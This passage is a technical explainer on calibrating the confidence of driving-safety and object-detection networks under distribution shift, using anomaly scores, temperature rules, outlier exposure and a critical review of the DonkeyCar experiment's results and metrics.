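The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones, so the temperature stays between $(1-g)T$ and $(1+g)T$. This prevents one extreme score from destroying the confidence in a good prediction. But with $g = 0.2$ and $T = 1.5$, the temperature can never exceed 1.8, so even a severe anomaly cannot lower the 0.98 confidence below 0.90.

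Shrinkage works on the probability instead of the logit. It takes a weighted average of 0.5 and the output after base scaling, $p_0 = \sigma(z/T_k)$:

$$q = (1-\lambda s)\,p_0 + \lambda s \times 0.5, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In the next table, the weights for the straight-line and shrinkage rules are chosen so that both rules match the exponential rule when $s = 1$ and the raw output is 0.98.

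| Rule | 0.98 at $s = 0$ | 0.98 at $s = 0.5$ | 0.98 at $s = 1$ | 0.999 at $s = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, $w = 1.2$ | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Straight line, $T_1 = 3.48$ | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Bounded, $w = 1.2$, $g = 0.2$ | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Shrinkage, $\lambda = 0.57$ | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The last column shows the main difference between shrinkage and a temperature, which is that only shrinkage caps the confidence. With these weights, shrinkage at $s = 1$ never returns more than about 0.72, whereas a logit of 14, like those found on CIFAR-10, would still give 0.94 with a temperature under the exponential rule. Shrinkage is therefore safer if an anomaly makes the logits very large. But it also flattens the difference between a fairly strong output and a very strong one, which may still be informative, and it did worse than dividing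 the logits on the DonkeyCar.

A temperature can also vary by input without an anomaly score. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature by how a prediction's confidence ranks among other predictions. Ranks stay the same when a shift inflates all logits together, which makes the method more stable. But the dark frame and the bright frame have the same output, so they would have the same rank and get the same temperature.

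### What a temperature cannot correct

Even a temperature that varies by input cannot move an output across 0.5, so the correction can make a confident "safe" uncertain but cannot change it to "unsafe". If only 40% of the dark frames that the predictor labels "safe" are safe, temperature scaling can lower the confidence only to just over 0.5, which is about 10 points too high.

The correction also weakens warnings. Suppose the predictor outputs a probability of 0.03 that the car will stay safe. The base temperature of 1.5 raises this to 0.09, and at $s = 1$ the exponential rule raises it to 0.33. That is reasonable if the predictor's warnings have become as unreliable as its reassurances. But an engineer who thinks of the anomaly score as a cautious adjustment may be surprised that it makes some strange frames look safer. (When a system should act on a probability of 0.33 depends on the costs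 of its actions.)

A temperature that varies by input can change the order of the outputs, unlike a single temperature. Under the same rule, a raw 0.98 at $s = 1$ becomes 0.69, while a raw 0.90 at $s = 0$ becomes 0.81. The AUROC can therefore rise or fall. In a related test, Tomani and colleagues used low confidence to separate pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes from ImageNet pictures, and DAC raised the AUROC from 84.9% to 85.5%.

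A base temperature below 1 can also cause problems. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that such temperatures, fitted on chest X-rays from one dataset and applied to another, raised the confidence of wrong predictions in all four settings tested. An anomaly-informed rule with such a base first has to undo that increase. With $T_k = 0.67$ and $w = 1.2$, the corrected confidence is higher than the raw confidence until $s$ reaches 0.33, so the network would be more confident on a mildly unusual frame than it would be without calibration.

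### Rules that can cross 0.5

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, let the score adjust both the scale and the constant in Platt scaling:

$$q = \sigma\bigl(z\,(1+g\tanh(w_1 s)) + b\,(1+g\tanh(w_2 s))\bigr).$$

When the constant $b$ is $-0.5$ and the anomaly score $s$ is 0, an output of 0.57 becomes 0.45. The score changes $b$ by at most a fraction $g$, so most of the shift is the same for every input.

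Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the calibration cases by some number and fits a curve to the outcomes that may rise or stay level but never fall. If five cases in order turn out unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe and safe, the curve merges the second and third, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The density-aware version sorts by a weighted sum of the output and the score,

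$$u = w_1 p + w_2 s + b.$$

Suppose the fit gives $u = p - 0.4s$ for a safety predictor. A dark frame with output $p = 0.98$ and anomaly score $s = 1$ then has $u = 0.58$, the same as a normal frame with an output of 0.58. Both get the probability that the calibration data support at that value, which may well be below 0.5. An output of 0.03 on the same dark frame would move further down instead of up towards 0.5. Such a rule treats an anomaly as evidence of danger, not only as a reason for doubt. Whether that is right depends on how the controller behaves in anomalous conditions.

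A more flexible rule needs more data to fit. In one configuration that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested, with ten object classes, the density-aware temperature had 20 parameters and the density-aware isotonic rule had 1,362.

### Images that belong to no class

With $K$ classes, the highest softmax probability can never be lower than $1/K$, even at an infinite temperature. For an image that belongs to none of the classes, every label is wrong and the correct confidence is zero. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, remove this floor by stretching the scale:

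$$r = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

With ten classes, this posterior rescaling turns a confidence of 0.1 into 0 and 0.55 into 0.5, and barely changes 0.95. With two labels, it turns 0.69 into about 0.37. Rescaling would be a mistake for a safety predictor because its two labels cover every outcome.

Rescaling helps only if the network's confidence on unfamiliar images is already close to the floor. Outlier exposure trains the network to bring it there. It adds a second term to the training loss, which applies to a large collection of unrelated images:

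$$L = \underbrace{-\ln p(y)}_{\text{familiar image}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \ln p(c)\Bigr)}_{\text{unrelated image}}.$$

The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With two labels, it is 1.97 when one label gets a probability of 0.98 and 0.69 when each gets 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images.

The calibration test used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. The error measure, given in per cent, is similar to the ECE but takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more.

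| Training images | Temperature scaling | With rescaling | With rescaling and outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 22.3 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 12.0 | 11.9 | 6.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the extra training. Rescaling alone made little difference, so the networks' confidence on unfamiliar images must usually have been well above the minimum.

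The outliers have to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues made them by adding noise to familiar images, the network memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other anomalies. The outliers' target labels can also be improved, since some unrelated images resemble one class more than another. *AOE* (2026) recalibrates these labels with a temperature learned during training.

### Fitting the weights without real anomalies

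Anomaly-informed calibration is meant to leave the network unchanged, whereas outlier exposure changes it. Mao and colleagues also use artificial outliers, but only to train the calibrator. They first fit each $T_k$ on held-out recordings of normal driving. They then distort recordings, compute the predictor's outputs and the anomaly scores, and fit the weights to the normal and distorted frames together. All prediction horizons share the same weights.

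The distorted frames are necessary because normal ones contain little information about $w$. For the exponential rule, the slope of the negative log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i\,(q_i - y_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the corrected logit of frame $i$, $q_i$ its corrected probability and $y_i$ the outcome. A frame with $s_i = 0$ contributes nothing, and clipping sets every normal frame with a below-average raw score to exactly 0. When a frame does have a high score and the predictor is overconfident about it, the sum pushes $w$ up.

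In the earlier example, the predictor outputs 0.98 everywhere but is right on 90% of bright frames and 60% of dark ones. Matching its confidence to its accuracy requires temperatures of about 1.77 and 9.6, respectively. If the anomaly score $s$ is 0 for bright frames and 1 for dark ones, fitting a weight of $\ln(9.6/1.77) = 1.69$ produces both temperatures.

But the engineer has no labelled dark frames, so they fit the weight on distorted frames instead. If the predictor is right on 75% of distorted frames with $s = 1$, the fitted weight is only 0.69. On dark frames, the rule then gives a confidence of 0.75, which is 15 points too high but still better than the 0.90 from ordinary scaling.

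To make their test fair, Mao and colleagues left out distortions that resembled the real faults. Their altered images had no blur or changes in brightness or contrast. For the dynamics, they replaced steering commands with those from another recording, offset commands in time and mismatched the speeds of images and commands, but did not freeze frames or add noise or delays to the commands. A calibrator with two weights has far less capacity to memorise a distortion than the network in the noise experiment.

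Distorting a recording afterwards does not change where the car went. In a darkened copy, for example, the controller was still steering from the original, brighter images. The calibrator can learn from the copy how often the predictor misreads dark images, but not how much worse the controller drives in the dark. If the controller drives much worse in the dark, the fitted weight will probably be too small.

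### Two assumptions behind the transfer

Mao and colleagues state two conditions under which weights learned from distortions carry over to real faults. Neither score may fall as a fault becomes more severe. And once the output $p$ and the scores are known, the type of fault $c$ should make almost no difference to the chance of staying safe:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid p, \rho, \delta, c) \approx P(\text{safe} \mid p, \rho, \delta).$$

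They do not claim to have verified either condition exactly. They regard the improvement on four different real faults as indirect support.

Some scores can violate the first condition. For example, a flow score or a reconstruction error might fall as fog thickens and contrast drops. A clipped score can technically meet the condition, but once it reaches 1, the calibrator applies the same correction to a dim room and a nearly black one.

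The second condition is harder to satisfy. Suppose someone lays a bright new carpet beside the track. The reconstruction error reaches its maximum, but the track looks the same and the predictor is still right 90% of the time. In a dark room that produces the same score, it is right 60% of the time. Whatever the value of $w$, the rule gives both frames the same probability, so that probability is wrong for at least one of them.

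The DonkeyCar's outcomes also differed by fault, with the car safe in 71% of the frames recorded with blur and 43% of those recorded with a processing delay. If an anomaly made the predictor's output worthless, the best estimate of the probability that the car was safe would be 0.71 for blur and 0.43 for the delay. Every temperature rule instead moves the probability towards 0.5 for both faults.

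### A larger test on street scenes

The experiments by Beemelmanns and colleagues show how much these rules help on a larger and more varied driving task. Their networks detect objects rather than predict safety. They place a three-dimensional box around each car, pedestrian or other object near the vehicle, and give a confidence that the object is real. The data come from nuScenes, a set of city driving scenes recorded with six cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. One network used the camera images and the other used the LiDAR data. To test shifted conditions, they used MultiCorrupt, which applies ten kinds of corruption to nuScenes at three levels of severity.

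Each network describes every candidate object with a list of 256 numbers. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained one normalizing flow per object class on the lists from correct detections in the training data. A low density under a flow marks a candidate that does not resemble the objects the network had found correctly. They standardized the density so that an average familiar object scores zero, so an object more typical than average can gain confidence. They fitted all the rules on part of the uncorrupted validation data.

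Their measure is a detection version of the ECE. It compares the average confidence in each bin with the bin's precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object. The table gives this error in per cent, averaged over the corruptions.

| Correction | Camera | Camera, with density | LiDAR | LiDAR, with density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.0 | – | 22.5 | – |
| One temperature for all classes | 12.3 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
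| One temperature per class | 10.3 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| Platt scaling per class | 7.99 | 7.77 | 7.04 | 6.78 |
| One isotonic curve for all classes | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| One isotonic curve per class | 7.45 | 7.21 | 7.08 | 6.90 |

Adding density lowered the average error in every row, but usually only slightly. For the camera network, the best method reduced the error from 13.04% to 7.21%. Isotonic regression with a separate curve for each class, which uses no anomaly score, accounts for 5.6 percentage points of that reduction, and density accounts for another 0.24, about 4% of the total. The remaining error was still more than twice the 2.96% that the same method reached on uncorrupted scenes.

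The drop from 15.7% to 10.0% for LiDAR is weaker evidence for density than its size suggests. With that single isotonic curve, density also cut the error on uncorrupted scenes from 9.9% to 5.2%, though there was no shift to detect. Separate curves for each class cut it to 1.9% without density. Density probably carried information about an object's class that the single curve otherwise lacked.

The small gain also depends on how well the density is estimated. With a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, the camera error under corruption was 7.43%, barely below the 7.45% without density. The flow took about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and the mixture took 0.6 milliseconds.

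Density helped more when the shift was a change of city. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera network on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The error was 10.11% without correction, 5.14% with isotonic regression for each class, and 3.65% when density was added. Density accounts for 1.5 points of the 6.5-point reduction, or 23%. One pair of cities is not much to generalise from, but a natural shift is a more realistic test than artificial snow.

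The method also corrects the network's uncertainty about where an object is. Ranges that should contain an object's true position 80% of the time are calibrated if 80% of them do. Under corruption, the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all such percentages, was 5.3 points for LiDAR with ordinary scaling for each class and 4.0 with density. For the camera, the gap fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 points.

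Ensembles did badly on this task, although they had done well on photographs. On uncorrupted scenes, six camera networks together had a detection error of 9.1%, compared with 8.6% for a single uncorrected network, and they found objects less accurately. Each network produces its own set of boxes, and the software has to match the boxes that refer to the same object. In crowded streets, it often merged neighbouring objects.

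### Where equal scores do not mean equal reliability

The averages hide large differences between the corruptions. The next table gives the detection error in per cent with one isotonic curve per class, before and after adding density.

| Corruption | Camera | Camera, with density | LiDAR | LiDAR, with density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 7.50 | 7.25 | 7.36 | 8.99 |
| Fog | 5.95 | 6.85 | 6.36 | 7.04 |
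| Motion blur | 6.27 | 6.74 | 4.70 | 4.89 |
| Excess brightness | 9.14 | 8.71 | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.39 | 6.50 | – | – |
| Fewer laser beams | – | – | 8.59 | 6.79 |
| Fewer laser points | – | – | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 11.04 | 9.35 |

Using density made calibration worse in 5 of the 11 cases. For the camera, the average improvement came entirely from the darkness corruption. Across the other four corruptions, using density raised the mean error slightly, from 7.21% to 7.39%.

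This is the pattern to expect if the second assumption fails. Fog and darkness may both make objects look unfamiliar to the density estimate but affect the network's precision to different degrees, so that a correction strong enough for one is too strong for the other. Beemelmanns and colleagues do not report whether the corrected network was overconfident or underconfident in fog, but their results on a second error measure are consistent with underconfidence. This measure compares confidence with how closely the boxes match the real objects, and a box that is slightly off counts as only partly correct. That standard is stricter than precision, so lowering confidence across the board would tend to reduce the error. In fog, using density reduced this second error from 23.8% to 21.8% while raising the first. Both changes would follow if density had pushed confidence below the network's actual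 precision.

The rule cannot separate the two conditions using a single score, but it could if a second score differed between them. This is why the DonkeyCar has separate perception and dynamics scores.

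## The DonkeyCar experiment

Mao and colleagues tested anomaly-informed calibration on a physical car with four real faults, two that altered the camera image and two that altered how the car moved. The correction reduced the safety predictor's average ECE under these faults from 0.274 to 0.116, but a predictor that ignored the camera would have had a similar ECE.

### The car and the recordings

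Hobbyists and researchers build Donkey cars from an open design. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a 1:16-scale Donkey car to compare driving in a simulator with driving on a real track. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the real car, which is a good reason to test monitors outside simulators too. They also point out that each steering decision changes the next camera image, so a network's errors on stored images don't reliably predict how the car will drive.

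Mao and colleagues divided their 25 recordings of normal driving into 68% for training, 16% for calibration and 16% for testing, without splitting any recording. They then made 37 recordings with faults, which they did not use for training or calibration. Each fault was active while the car was driving, so it affected both the camera images and the car's path.

| Fault | Recordings | Frames | Share of frames safe |
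| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkness | 7 | 4,858 | 63.4% |
| Blur | 8 | 4,703 | 70.7% |
| Steering bias | 17 | 10,117 | 47.6% |
| Processing delay | 5 | 2,575 | 42.6% |
| All | 37 | 22,253 | |

The labels come from the overhead camera, which a car in ordinary use would not have. They depend on how far the car is from its line, so a frame can count as unsafe while the car is still on the track. For this measure, Mao and colleagues cite *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020), in which the learning programs had to avoid a simpler failure, driving off the track.

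Only 52.5% of the normal frames are safe, which is oddly a smaller share than for the blurred or darkened frames. The normal recordings may include deliberately poor driving, to give the predictor enough examples of both outcomes. Whatever the reason, the faults in this experiment made conditions unfamiliar but did not always make them more dangerous.

### The networks behind the scores

The safety predictor is a small convolutional network with 2.6 million adjustable numbers. Alongside it runs a world model, which exists to supply the anomaly scores and has two parts. A variational autoencoder compresses the 12,288 pixel values of a frame into a code of 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the frame from the code. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, takes the codes and driving commands of 100 frames and forecasts how the code will change:

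$$z_{t+1} = z_t + g_t \odot \Delta z_t.$$

Here $\Delta z_t$ is the predicted change, and the gate $g_t$ sets how much of that change to apply to each number in the code. To forecast 50 steps ahead, the network must take its own forecasts as inputs, and small errors can grow. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced real codes with the network's own forecasts more and more often during training. After training, they froze all these networks.

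### The perception score

The perception score $\rho$ comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error $e(y_t)$. The monitor averages the error over the last 100 frames and compares the result with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in normal driving:

$$\rho_t = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma}\left[\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=0}^{99} e(y_{t-j}) - \mu\right]\right).$$

The score reaches 1 when the average is two standard deviations above normal, which happens sooner with stranger images. If the lights go out and every dark frame has an error 20 standard deviations above normal, the score reaches 1 after 10 frames. If a mild blur raises each frame's error by only four standard deviations, it takes 50 frames, or five seconds at ten frames a second.

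### The dynamics score

The dynamics score $\delta$ summarises 12 measurements of the last 100 frames and of the world model's forecast:

| What the monitor examines | Measurements |
| --- | --- |
| The world model's uncertainty | Mean, peak and variability over the forecast |
| The pattern of steering | Longest stretch of constant steering; longest such stretch while turning; share of turning time with constant steering; frequency of reversals; jerkiness; average command |
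| The timing of steering | Strongest correlation between steering changes and changes in the image code; the lag at which that correlation peaks; share of rapid oscillation in the steering |

The world model makes 20 forecasts with dropout switched on, and the monitor measures uncertainty by how much they differ. Jerkiness is the average of $|u_{t+1} - 2u_t + u_{t-1}|$, where $u_t$ is the steering command. Commands of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give zero because the steering changes at a steady rate, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.3.

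The Mahalanobis distance from normal driving combines the 12 measurements into one score. The score rises with any departure from normal, so both unusually smooth and unusually jerky steering count as anomalies. The small constant that keeps the covariance matrix invertible has little effect on calibration. When Mao and colleagues varied it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, the average ECE changed by less than 0.0002.

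### Nine views and two weights

The method also uses test-time augmentation, in which the predictor processes the original frame and eight altered copies, and the system averages the nine results. The perception and dynamics scores then raise the temperature, each with its own weight.

Mao and colleagues fitted the two weights to normal and distorted recordings together. When the distorted frames outnumbered the normal ones by more than two to one, they used only a subset of the distorted frames to keep the distortions from dominating the fit. They repeated the calibration with five random splits of the normal calibration data. Each ECE they report is an average over these splits and over predictions from 5 to 50 steps ahead.

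### How much the predictor lost

The faults damaged the predictor's ranking as well as its calibration. The next table gives the AUROC for ranking safe frames above unsafe ones, before any correction. The mean also includes horizons beyond the four shown.

| Condition | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.986 | 0.966 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
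| Darkness | 0.834 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.676 |
| Blur | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.712 | 0.682 | 0.774 |
| Steering bias | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.763 |
| Processing delay | 0.871 | 0.822 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.756 |

In the dark, forecasts 50 steps ahead were barely better than guessing. The uncorrected ECE was 0.365. If the predictor was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy was 0.365 below its average confidence, and so at most 63.5%. Always answering "safe" would have been right about as often, since 63.4% of the dark frames were safe.

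### The calibration results

The table gives the ECE for each fault. Like isotonic regression, histogram binning is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces every output in a bin with the share of safe outcomes in that bin.

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Steering bias | Processing delay | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
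| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Platt scaling | 0.311 | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.332 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| Histogram binning | 0.345 | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.238 | 0.254 |
| DAC, simplified | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Both anomaly scores, no augmentation | 0.195 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.142 |
| Full method | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

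Temperature scaling removed about a fifth of the calibration error. The more flexible methods removed less, probably because they fitted the details of normal driving more closely and those details changed under the faults. The full method had the lowest error for every fault. The methods also ranked consistently on two other calibration measures, one of which uses bins with equal numbers of frames.

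Darkness still had the largest error after the full correction. Clipping may be part of the reason, since it stops the temperature from rising once both scores reach 1. Mao and colleagues list faults more severe than the training distortions as a limitation.

To find out which ingredients matter, they also tested partial versions of the method:

| Version | Mean ECE |
| --- | --- |
| Augmentation only | 0.162 |
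| Augmentation and dynamics score | 0.148 |
| Augmentation and perception score | 0.116 |
| Augmentation and both scores | 0.116 |
| Both scores, no augmentation | 0.142 |
| Both scores, no augmentation, shrinking probabilities towards 0.5 | 0.174 |

The dynamics score helps somewhat on its own, but it does not improve average calibration once the perception score is included. It makes little difference even for the faults it was meant to catch. Adding it to the perception score and augmentation lowered the ECE from 0.078 to 0.076 for the steering bias and from 0.128 to 0.127 for the delay, but raised it by 0.003 for darkness and 0.004 for blur.

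### Two versions, two conclusions

From the start, Ruchkin had planned separate anomaly scores for perception, dynamics and control, as proposed in *CPS*, the abstract of the National Science Foundation grant that funded the study. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Mao and colleagues followed this reasoning and presented the dynamics score as a way to detect faults that image-based scores miss, since a worn servo or a slow processor does not affect the camera.

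In the revision, they drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same results. They report that the perception score captures most dynamics faults, and that the dynamics score makes no significant difference to calibration ($p = 0.66$). This happens because of feedback between steering and camera. A biased servo turns the car slightly too far, the car leaves its usual line, and the camera records the track from a position that was rare in training. The autoencoder then reconstructs the image badly, even though the camera is working properly.

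The detection results fit this explanation. Here the AUROC measures how well each score ranks faulty frames above normal ones:

| Score | Darkness | Blur | Steering bias | Processing delay | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.542 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.490 | 0.535 | 0.485 |
| Size of the feature vector | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.562 | 0.732 | 0.658 |
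| Perception score (revision) | 0.899 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.830 |

The perception score detected both dynamics faults slightly better than it detected blur, which is a fault of the image itself. (Entropy did about as well as the maximum softmax probability, with a mean of 0.543.)

The first version gave the same five figures as the last row, but labeled them as results of the combined score. Two different scores are unlikely to agree to three decimals on four faults, so one of the labels was probably wrong. If the revision's label is correct, the first version's figures were never evidence that combining the scores improves detection. Mao and colleagues still describe the dynamics score as a direct and interpretable sign of a dynamics fault. That use is reasonable, since a mechanic cannot tell from a high perception score whether to check the lens or the servo.

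The description of the safety predictor also changed. In the first version, the predictor works on the world model's codes, and in the revision it works directly on camera images.

The new conclusion may not extend to other vehicles. The DonkeyCar's track is short and has sharp turns, so a steering fault soon puts the car somewhere unusual. On a wide, straight road, the view might look ordinary for much longer. The perception score may also respond late, because the car has to drift before the images change. SelfOracle, which relies on the same kind of error, responded late when Grewal and colleagues tested it with faulty driving networks. An AUROC over all frames mixes those from before and after the drift, so it does not measure how early a score responds.

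Alternatively, the faulty recordings may have differed from the normal ones in some incidental way, such as the daylight in the room, which an autoencoder would also detect. One could check the scores of the opening frames of the steering-bias recordings, before the car has had time to drift. If the explanation in the revision is right, those scores should be normal.

### What the 37% improvement includes

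Mao and colleagues' main result is an ECE 37% lower than that of DAC, the best existing method they tested (0.116 against 0.184). But their method averages nine views of each frame, while their version of DAC uses one. Augmentation alone, without an anomaly score, already gives a lower ECE than DAC. Using anomaly scores without augmentation gives an ECE of 0.142, about 23% lower than DAC's.

The scores' contribution also depends on whether they are added before or after augmentation. Going from temperature scaling to the full method lowers the ECE by 0.102. The scores account for 0.076 of that (about 75%) if they are added first, but only 0.046 (about 45%) if they are added after augmentation. Their effects overlap, presumably because both lower confidence on many of the same frames.

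The DAC baseline was at a disadvantage because it did not use the distorted recordings, in addition to having a single layer and a fixed weight. Tomani and colleagues designed DAC to work without such data because distorting the calibration images builds in an assumption about which shifts will occur. Some of them had earlier fitted ordinary calibrators to distorted images. A similar baseline for the DonkeyCar, with a single temperature fitted to the same mixture of normal and distorted frames, would show how much of the improvement comes from the anomaly scores and how much from having seen distorted data.

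The statistical tests are less decisive than they look. Mao and colleagues compared methods on 20 pairs of results, one for each combination of four faults and five calibration splits, and found $p < 10^{-4}$ for the full method against temperature scaling, DAC and augmentation alone. The five splits change the calibration data but not the test recordings, so the 20 pairs are far from independent. If each fault counted once, there would be four pairs, and the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value would be 0.125, even with an improvement on all four. The standard deviation of 0.003 around the 0.116 has the same limitation, because it measures variation between calibration splits and not between recordings or cars.

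The improvement over temperature scaling is still not in doubt for these recordings, because it is large and appears for every fault. *New preprint* (2026), the Safe Autonomous Systems laboratory's announcement of the work, says that the method "somehow" manages to generalise to unseen anomalies.

### Always answering 0.5

Because a constant output can have a low ECE, it is worth comparing the full method with a predictor that always outputs 0.5. Such a predictor labels every frame "safe" with confidence 0.5, so its ECE is the difference between 0.5 and the share of safe frames. Mao and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it is easy to calculate from the safe shares in their recordings:

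| | Darkness | Blur | Steering bias | Processing delay | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of frames safe | 0.634 | 0.707 | 0.476 | 0.426 | |
| ECE, always answering 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.207 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| ECE, full method | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The constant has a slightly lower average error than the full method and does better on three of the four faults. These figures are approximate because the safe shares cover all frames, whereas the forecasts leave out the first part of each recording, since each forecast needs 100 earlier frames and concerns an outcome up to 50 steps later. Even if the figures changed by a few hundredths, an ECE near 0.11 on these recordings would not be evidence that the confidence contains useful information.

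The constant is not necessarily the better safety predictor, because ECE does not measure how well a predictor separates safe frames from unsafe ones. The constant's AUROC is 0.5, while the DonkeyCar predictor had an average of 0.676 to 0.774 under the four faults. These figures are only a guide to the corrected predictor, since a temperature that depends on anomaly scores can change the ranking, but the corrected predictor very probably still separates safe frames from unsafe ones to some extent.

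Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, used a similar trick to show the problem in image classification. They took a vision transformer that classified 85.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced all its confidences with one number, its average accuracy on held-out photographs. The ECE fell to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% after temperature scaling. Accuracy was the same because the predicted labels had not changed. Judged only by accuracy and ECE, the constant looked better, although it gave easy and hard photographs the same confidence. Its log loss was much worse, at 1.45 compared with 0.57 for temperature scaling.

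### What a proper scoring rule would add

The log loss is a proper scoring rule, a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. It is the same quantity as the negative log-likelihood used to fit a temperature. The Brier score is another proper scoring rule. It is the average of $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the output and $y$ is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one.

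These scores measure calibration and informativeness together. Consider all the frames with the same output $q$, and let $c$ be the share of them that turn out safe. The average of $(q-y)^2$ over those frames equals the squared distance from $q$ to $c$ plus the variance of the outcomes, which is $c(1-c)$. Averaging over all outputs gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(1-c)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

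The refinement error is small when the outputs sort frames into groups that are nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe. A constant output puts every frame in one group, so its refinement error is as large as it can be. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this decomposition, which also covers the log loss.

An invented example shows how the ECE and the Brier score can disagree. Suppose half the frames from a dark room show situations where the car stays safe 90% of the time, and the other half show situations where it stays safe 30% of the time. An overconfident predictor outputs 0.98 for the safer half and 0.08 for the other.

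| Predictor | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident but informative | 0.15 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.177 |

The constant predictor has a better ECE but a clearly worse Brier score. For the DonkeyCar, it would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693 on every fault, whatever the share of safe frames. If the corrected predictor scored below these benchmarks in the dark, its confidence would be informative there.

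A proper score might also make the anomaly scores look more useful, because the ECE cannot separately measure a reduction in refinement error. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that an ordinary temperature leaves the refinement error unchanged, so any gain in log loss must come from better calibration. But a temperature that varies with the anomaly score can separate a reliable 0.98 on a bright frame from an unreliable 0.98 on a dark one, which would lower the refinement error over a mixture of normal and faulty driving.

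Within the dark recordings, the benefit might be much smaller. If nearly all dark frames have a perception score of 1, they get nearly the same temperature, and the correction does little to distinguish safe dark frames from dangerous ones. Berta and colleagues show that the refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. An engineer could estimate this error by refitting a calibrator on some of the dark recordings and measuring the loss on the others.

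Researchers disagree about the role of calibration measures in evaluation. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that these measures should be used only to diagnose faults during development, not to judge how good a system's probabilities are. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score alongside the calibration error. Their approach seems better suited to a safety predictor whose output people will read, because it matters to them whether 0.9 really means 90%. Tomani and colleagues reported both Brier scores and ECE when they introduced DAC, and both improved.

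### Normal driving

On normal test recordings, the full method had an ECE of 0.121, slightly higher than its average under the faults. Mao and colleagues describe this as preserving the predictor's performance, but they give no figure for normal driving before the correction, so we can't tell whether the correction helped or hurt. This matters because calibrators tuned for shifted data usually get much worse on familiar data, as Tomani and colleagues observe.

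On normal frames, too, always answering 0.5 would give a lower ECE than the predictor's 0.121. It would be about 0.025, because 52.5% of these frames are safe. Underconfidence is one plausible reason for the predictor's higher ECE. The predictor ranks normal frames very well, and averaging nine views may lower its confidence where high confidence was justified. The ECE alone cannot confirm this.

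### Running time

The correction itself takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond. Nearly all the time goes into the anomaly scores. Mao and colleagues measured the following times per prediction, starting from scratch each time:

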